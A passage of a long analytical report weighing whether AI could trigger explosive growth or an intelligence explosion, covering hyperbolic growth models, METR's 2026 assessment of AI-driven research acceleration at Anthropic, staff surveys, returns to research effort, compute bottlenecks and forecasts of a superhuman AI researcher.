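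Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gets the same median of 2047. He presents it as an outside view and contrasts it with a reasonable inside view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poor countries catch up.

Output can't become infinite. Roodman points out that the time new inventions take to spread would alone keep growth finite, though it could still be enormous. When he added natural resources to a version of the model, the boom used them up and the economy collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash, and he doesn't treat the model's date of 2047 as a prediction.

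Even taken literally, the model gives little support to a forecast of social transformation by 2029, because the range for its median date starts at 2031. A simpler curve that Roodman drew through the same data has output reaching $500 trillion in 2037. Reaching that level from $73.6 trillion in 2019 would require average growth of about 11% a year, while the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

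### Bad data, few revolutions and a steady century

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from periods with no reliable figures. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates both Kremer and Hanson used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman's first two data points are 5,000 years apart, so they can't show whether growth in between was smooth or came in bursts. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had built a similar model admitted that the data may be too poor for advanced mathematics to improve on an ordinary argument.

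The studies also share much of their data. Estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of ancient population multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman's starting value, for example, is four million people at $400 each. Agreement between the output and population curves for antiquity therefore adds little evidence.

Hanson extrapolates from only two jumps in growth speed, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which are too few to show how much such jumps usually vary. His doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks look precise only because those two jumps happened to be similar in size. If the next jump were ten times smaller, the economy would double in a few months rather than weeks, which would still be far faster than today.

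Recent economic growth is the most serious problem for the idea of continuous acceleration. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes growth as roughly constant since 1900. Growth per person in rich countries has been fairly steady for more than a century, even though they invented computers, antibiotics and the internet during that time. Under the equation for hyperbolic growth, it should have sped up.

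Roodman found the same problem when he tested his model. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data and compared its forecast with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while all four values since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. So the model underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it in recent decades. Hanson had also tried a hyperbolic curve, but his best fit reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes.

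Growth could still accelerate again. It has slowed before and then sped up, and in 1700 few people would have guessed that the economy would one day double every 15 or 20 years. The long record gives good reason to think a big change in growth is possible this century, but much less reason to expect one in the next three years, since growth has not turned upward for decades and would have to do so very soon.

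### AI as extra researchers

*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes how falling population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity and suggests how the feedback loop between population and technology might start again. For most of history, better technology produced more people, some of whom improved the technology. Now better technology mostly produces more money. A country can spend the money on research, but it can't quickly get more researchers, because each takes about 25 years to raise and educate. If AI systems could do research, a company could turn money directly into researchers.

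AI could add workers much faster than human population growth ever did. Even at its peak growth rate in 1968, the human population would have taken about 33 years to double. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year. If the chips made one year could run 270 million AI workers, those made the next year could run about 540 million. James Pethokoukis (2026) calls it an amazing coincidence that smart machines are arriving just as the human population heads for decline.

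Hanson uses a similar argument to explain how an economy could double in months. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything they need, the economy could already double that fast. They can't make human workers, who take decades to double in number, but they could make AI workers. He expects energy or raw materials to run short eventually, but only after a lot of growth.

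The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts are very sensitive to their assumption about how output scales with capital. Suppose AI replaces all human labour, so output depends only on capital, *K*, which includes machines and AI workers. If output is proportional to *K*^*α* and people invest a fixed share of that output, then the growth rate of capital is proportional to *K*^(*α* − 1). This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with *α* − 1 in place of *B*. Growth speeds up towards infinity if *α* is even slightly above 1, and gradually slows if it is slightly below.

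The objection is correct about infinity, but it is weaker against the prediction of very fast growth. If *α* were 0.9, for example, capital would have to grow a thousandfold before its growth rate fell by half. An economy that began by doubling every year would be unrecognisable long before diminishing returns slowed it much.

AI must also be able to replace researchers, not just help them, which is a harder condition to meet. If a person has to choose each problem and check each result, the number of people limits how many AI researchers are useful, and the loop stays broken. The world's growth rate can't yet show whether AI has met this condition, because a company's research could speed up well before the effect was large enough to appear in world economic figures.

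## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Employees of AI companies are best placed to know whether AI is speeding up AI research, but those companies have a large financial stake in the answer. For most of 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond what the companies chose to publish.

On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, published the results of a long study inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Both conclusions are uncertain, but the second is much less certain than the first.

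### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team at Anthropic, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written, and figures for training compute (the computing power used to train models). Anthropic turned down a few requests it considered too sensitive.

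The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into a single score. Combining them helps because each benchmark is useful for only a limited time. A test that challenged the models of 2023 is usually too easy for those of 2026.

To measure acceleration, an analyst picks a date, works out how fast scores rose before and after it, and divides the later rate by the earlier one:

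acceleration = *b*₂ / *b*₁

Here *b*₁ is the number of points gained per year before the date and *b*₂ the number gained per year after it. For example, if a company's models gained 10 points a year before the date and 19 a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR split Anthropic's scores at October 2025 and got an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

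That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2, but it would not be surprised if the true value were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its team disagreed about this.

The METR team hadn't expected much acceleration, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

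### A faster rate or a single jump

The calculation divides by the earlier rate, so if that rate is too low, the acceleration comes out too high. In the invented example, if the models had really gained 13 points a year before the change, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

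METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations, and nobody has shown which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading.

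A single good model can also look like a lasting shift to faster progress. Suppose a company's scores rise 10 points a year, but one year an unusually successful model adds another 9. Scores rise 19 points that year, but the underlying rate hasn't changed, and the next year will probably bring only 10. As thezvi admits, someone looking only at Anthropic's released models can argue that a model called Claude Mythos was a one-time jump of this kind.

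The best evidence against a single jump comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. It finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and their scores kept rising at the faster rate. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic reported in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included new unreleased models. The continued rise in scores is a good reason to believe the change is lasting, but outsiders can't test the unreleased models, and even METR had only restricted access to them.

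The index is also limited because it mostly covers tasks that a program or another AI model can grade. It is much easier to check whether a repaired program passes its tests than to grade a decision about whether a line of research deserves another six months, and AI may have improved less at decisions like that. METR therefore limits its claim to "well-specified tasks". It also gives reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen again.

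### The public record

Public data show that AI progress has sped up since 2023, but they suggest a cause other than AI speeding up AI research. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether a single steady trend since 2023 could explain each of four measures of AI ability. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

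Two separate trends fitted these three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted nearly as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

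Progress can accelerate sharply without AI doing much of the research, as it did when people invented reasoning models, and this matters for METR's estimate. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about 11 months into METR's 19-month baseline period. If, for illustration, Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year until then and 25 points a year since, the baseline would average about 16 points a year. Progress after October 2025 would then look about 1.5 times as fast, even though the rate had not changed since February. METR does think causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

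METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, should help show whether AI research has sped up, but it no longer works well for the strongest models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. By METR's figures, it rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If AI research had sped up since then, the time horizon should now be doubling more often.

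But METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Once a model can do nearly all of the tasks, METR can't tell whether its true horizon is 30 hours or 300. The estimates were already getting rough before that point, because results on a handful of very long tasks can change them a lot. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying, about the huge margin of error for Opus 4.6, that staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they published. So time horizons are good evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but they can't confirm or refute an acceleration after that.

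Revenue growth seems to have accelerated too, though partly because faster-growing Anthropic makes up more of the total. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share would have increased the combined growth rate even if neither company had sped up.

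### How much of the credit goes to AI

Training with more computing power usually produces better models, even if a company's researchers have no new ideas. If Anthropic had started to increase its training compute much faster after October 2025, that alone might have explained the rising scores. METR saw the figures and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

That leaves many other possible explanations. Anthropic might have hired better people, bought better data, run more experiments or had a good year. METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons from the public version. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the full report.

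Anthropic employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work played a smaller part. So the number of good human researchers still limits what Anthropic can do. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Cotra explains why AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

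Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour. To double that pace, a company needs four times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She ends up with a speed-up of very roughly 10 times for each researcher.

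This calculation assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that is very unlikely. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but on 22 November he argued that METR had ruled out only training compute. He reasons that if AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company will give them more chips. Using one of Greenblatt's models, he calculates that doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

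Six days later he went further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used another formula from Greenblatt, in which *L* is research labour and *C* is the compute that researchers use:

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labour by *K*, and the company responds by also multiplying compute by *K*. Together, these multiply progress by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, with 55% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. If labour and compute together explain the 80% that METR credited to AI, AI's own work accounts for 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

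He is probably right that METR's 80% includes some of the effect of extra compute, but 44% may be too low. Chips are expensive and scarce, so a company that wants more for experiments may have to take them from paying customers or its next training run. If Anthropic couldn't increase experiment compute as fast as AI increased its researchers' output, AI should get credit for more of the speed-up. And if it bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then in a sense AI caused the whole speed-up. The distinction still matters because a company can't keep speeding up this way unless it keeps getting more chips.

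### Asking the staff

In October 2026, Anthropic employees reported in informal polls on Slack, an office chat program, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figure is close to the 10 that Cotra's calculation requires, but that doesn't necessarily mean either number supports the other.

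METR called the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Staff answered with an emoji, presumably without much thought. Making each employee faster also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code ten times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

METR has found that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In its early 2025 trial, using AI made software developers take 19% longer on tasks (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they thought it had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results were hard to interpret, because it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and because it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR believes AI probably helped developers more in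 early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Survey estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median person reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who asks an AI system for ten charts instead of drawing one by hand is working faster, but the other nine charts may not be worth much. METR doubted that even the increase in value was this large.

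In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small and the questions were too crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR has therefore discounted staff surveys that suggested AI was doing little, as well as those that suggested it was doing a great deal.

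A count of finished work avoids some of these problems. Anthropic staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But he had to assume that each line of code was as good as before and that the code was no wordier. This is generous, because AI systems often write more code than a job needs. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

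Tadepalli suggests a better test, asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI. He considers a sevenfold speed-up, well below the polls' estimates. A team whose members all work seven times as fast gets much more done than a team seven times the size, because large teams waste effort on coordination and duplicate each other's work. If seven times the speed is worth 7², or 49, times the staff, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers than to lose its AI. By the same reasoning, it should be more willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute. He doubts Anthropic's researchers would agree to either.

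OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. To make up for losing 40% of the staff, each remaining person would have to be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as productive. If value again grows with the square of speed, the speed-up is the square root of 1.67, or about 1.3. The compute answer also gives about 1.3. A speed-up of that size would make overall progress only about 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

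This is a strong objection to the 12-fold figure, but it doesn't justify replacing 12 with 1.3. OpenAI asked about the newest models relative to GPT-5.2, which was already a useful research assistant, whereas Anthropic's staff compared the newest model with no AI at all. OpenAI's researchers may also have had weaker models than Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat above 1.3. Asking Anthropic's staff OpenAI's question, with no AI as the alternative, would be more informative.

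### The evidence from other companies, and the missing pages

If AI research assistants now drive progress, the companies with the best assistants should be pulling ahead. Google DeepMind seemed to be falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and some observers no longer counted it among the leaders. By November, its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models scored very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI assistance isn't yet decisive, because DeepMind caught up without any sign of better internal models, and its own results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's.

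The comparison is a little unfair because the Gemini model that looked weak in the spring was a Flash model, from Google's smaller and cheaper line. Google also has enormous computing resources, which could help it catch up even if AI were speeding up its rivals' research. DeepMind's recovery is therefore evidence against the idea that one company has begun to pull further and further ahead, but only weak evidence against a moderate speed-up at Anthropic.

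Outsiders can't settle these disputes with METR's evidence, because most of what METR found most informative isn't public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed that material. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, so readers who saw it all might still disagree.

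Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of its conclusions, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His explanation is plausible, but it would also be convenient if the evidence were weak.

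Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear about faster progress. But its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause, so it also has a reason to report less than a doubling. Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

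Anthropic's public statements have leaned towards the lower figure. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This evidence makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the acceleration to impress investors.

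The rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores is a disputed measurement. AI's share of the credit is an inference, and the 80% figure is a guess by people who saw evidence that nobody else can check. The most useful quantity for forecasting is the *AI-attributable acceleration*, the factor by which using AI in AI research speeds up AI progress. If progress is *a* times as fast as before and AI is responsible for a share *s* of the increase, this factor is roughly 1 + *s*(*a* − 1).

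| Assumptions | AI-attributable acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, 80% due to AI | 1.7 |
| METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, 44% due to AI (Tadepalli) | 1.4 |
| METR's 1.4 with other developers included, 80% due to AI | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's survey, as Tadepalli reads it | 1.1 |

The first row matches the estimate of about 1.7 by Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But they used METR's findings, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The last row is probably too low, because it leaves out whatever help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2. A figure between 1.3 and 1.7 seems reasonable for Anthropic in late 2026. There is less reason to apply that range to the whole industry, because METR has examined only one company this closely, and that company may be the one where AI helps most.

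## Whether faster research leads to superhuman AI

If AI makes a company's research 1.7 times as fast and the speedup stays at that level, the company will reach each milestone sooner, but there will be no intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research further, so that the next improvement comes sooner. Better AI can do more research, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The relative size of these two effects partly determines whether a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would lead to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) within months or only after many years.

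### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has a SAR and lets it do all the research. The company runs many copies of it on its chips to look for better software, including training methods, data and code. With better software, the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones, and these improve the software again. Nobody has to build a factory first, so one round of improvement might take only weeks or months.

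Automating AI research could give a company a workforce of millions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's daily output, the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies employ. This estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

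To see whether such a workforce would keep speeding up, let *A* be the quality of the software and *E* the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much effort, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

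(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *c* is a constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Economists usually express this as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, which they call the *returns to research effort*. When *r* is above 1, each doubling in software quality comes sooner than the last. When it is below 1, each takes longer.

For example, let *β* be 1, so that the same effort produces half the percentage improvement once the software is twice as good. If *r* is 1.2, then *λ* is also 1.2, and twice the effort produces 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as much progress. Because ideas are harder to find, we halve that to 1.15, so the software improves 1.15 times as fast and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, twice the effort produces only 1.74 times as much progress, and the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. Suppose the first doubling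 takes four months in both cases.

| Doubling | Months at *r* = 1.2 | Months at *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2nd | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 4th | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 10th | 1.1 | 13.9 |
| Total for ten doublings | 23 | 81 |

At *r* = 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take 4/(1 − 0.87), or about 31 months. The curve reaches infinity at that point, as von Foerster's population curve did. Real software can't improve infinitely, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

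If a company fully automated its research at the end of 2027, its software would improve more than a thousandfold by the end of 2029 at *r* = 1.2, and about 24-fold at *r* = 0.8. Progress might be faster than this at the start, since a company that went from a few thousand human researchers to millions of AI ones would be unlikely to begin at its old pace. The equation estimates how fast software would improve, but it can't predict when a TED-AI would arrive, because nobody knows how many doublings separate a SAR from a TED-AI.

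### How weak the estimates of *r* are

Researchers estimate *r* from fields where they can measure both the number of people working and the progress they made. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, cites work by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found values of around 1.25 for software such as computer vision and chess programs. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging the estimates across these areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

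All of these central estimates are above 1, which is the main support for Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an early case that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But the estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats the evidence as suggestive but not conclusive.

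The data are also rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they defined the field too narrowly, they missed researchers in neighboring fields whose ideas also helped. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make *r* look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make *r* look too low.

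The speed of an explosion depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, so even an exact value of *r* wouldn't determine it. *GATE* sets *λ* at 0.4 and *β* at 0.32. Its *r* of 1.25 is slightly higher than in the example above, but the difference between *λ* and *β* is only 0.08. Each doubling would then take 0.95 times as long as the last, and if the first took four months, the whole series would take 74 months instead of 31. A forecaster could therefore accept that *r* is above 1 and still expect very little acceleration by 2029.

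*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) also uses Ho and Whitfill's averages, but only for illustration. It points out that an equation of this kind gives a single date without showing how uncertain that date is.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even fully automated research could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. A machine able to design better machines therefore wouldn't necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the acceleration is *self-sustaining*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding people and chips. We can't tell from Anthropic's recent speed-up, because the company was adding both.

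They estimate this by tracing the effect of a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that scores one point higher makes research more productive by some percentage, *x*. Training then becomes more efficient by about the same percentage, judging by recent years, when research inputs and efficiency both roughly tripled annually. More efficient training raises the next model's score by about 6.5 times *x*. If *x* is 15%, the gain is 6.5 × 0.15, or about one point, so each one-point gain leads to another. If *x* is smaller, each gain is smaller than the last unless the company keeps adding resources.

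There is no good measurement of *x*. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them four times as productive. If that was true, and AI had given them no help at the start, productivity rose by about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Each point would then have sped up research enough to produce about 0.6 of the next. The true figure was probably lower, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them and because research also depends on chips.

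This is the best evidence that no self-sustaining explosion had begun by mid-2026. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In October, Anthropic's staff reported twice as much productivity with the newest internal model as they had with Claude Mythos 5. Since 1.15^5 is about 2, a doubling would put the gain above 15% per point if the newer model scored fewer than five points higher. These reports came from the emoji polls that METR considered very weak evidence, so they can't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but they make the 9% figure look out of date.

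### Not enough chips for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Suppose 1,000 human researchers share 100,000 chips, or 100 each. If a million AI researchers replace them and the company buys no more chips, every ten of them would have to share one chip.

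How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can make up for missing experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula that economists use for such questions. With equal weights on labour, *L*, and computing power, *K*, it is:

research speed = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The lower *ρ* is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. When *ρ* is negative and *L* grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* approaches zero, so the speed can never exceed (½)^(1/*ρ*) times its starting value. At *ρ* = −0.2 the limit is 32. At *ρ* = −1 it is 2, so even a company with infinitely many brilliant AI researchers would work only twice as fast. Nobody has a good estimate of *ρ* for AI research.

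*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that if *ρ* is negative, software alone can produce explosive growth only under conditions in which a fixed team of humans would also have produced it. No human team has done so. "Explosive" here means growth without any limit. At *ρ* = −0.2, growth would not be explosive in that sense, but a company working 32 times as fast would still do a year's research in eleven or twelve days, which might be enough to get from a SAR to a TED-AI.

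Ho and Whitfill reach a more pessimistic result in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research progress, the returns to adding researchers alone fall to about a third. Their range then drops from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold of 1. They think better evidence will have to come from experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power.

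Small experiments may not be a good substitute for large ones either. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the ideas most helpful to the largest models also take the most computing power to find and test. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so a researcher with only a few chips might have dismissed it.

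Researchers can sometimes predict the results of large runs from small ones, and a SAR might get much better at this. The Indian Express also reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, though thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. This finding is mildly reassuring about the next few months, but we can infer little from it about a time when millions of AI researchers need chips, because human researchers were still directing the work when METR looked.

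Training time also limits the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues say that a major training run can take three months or more. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the fourth doubling takes only 2.6 months, so software would have to double in quality in less time than one such run takes. A company could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much.

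Erdil gives these limits a lot of weight. In a 2025 essay, he estimated about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast within a decade and stay that fast for at least a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubled. He gave this low estimate even though his own work had found values of *r* above 1. He admitted that his arguments were "not very strong". If they failed, he thought such an acceleration was about as likely as not, which implies that he saw roughly a 20% chance that they would fail.

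### Research that is hard to score

Companies can train AI most cheaply on problems that a computer can grade, which leaves out most judgements about where to take research next. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle on METR's usual tests. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it can handle only a third to a half of the length it can on METR's tests. The gap in task length between the easiest work to check and ordinary company work could therefore be a factor of 40 to 60.

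Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar argument from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. The length of OpenAI's real internal tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything as detailed, so his argument doesn't cover the company where METR found the acceleration.

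The parts of research that are hard for AI to improve could limit overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a "growth spurt", which would look like the start of an intelligence explosion for a while and then stop.

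Chan and colleagues reply that AI research should be one of the easiest kinds of work to automate, partly because AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. But Erdil thinks a researcher's job has as many messy details as other office work, and that people who expect it to be automated early are thinking only of writing code and interpreting experiments.

So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. But when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, the models won 50% of the comparisons in 2025 and 64% in April 2026, which suggests that research judgement is not out of reach for AI.

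### The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues used it to update their forecast. They first estimated when each of several trends would lead to a SAR. They then went back to their more complicated computer model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's findings.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
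| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
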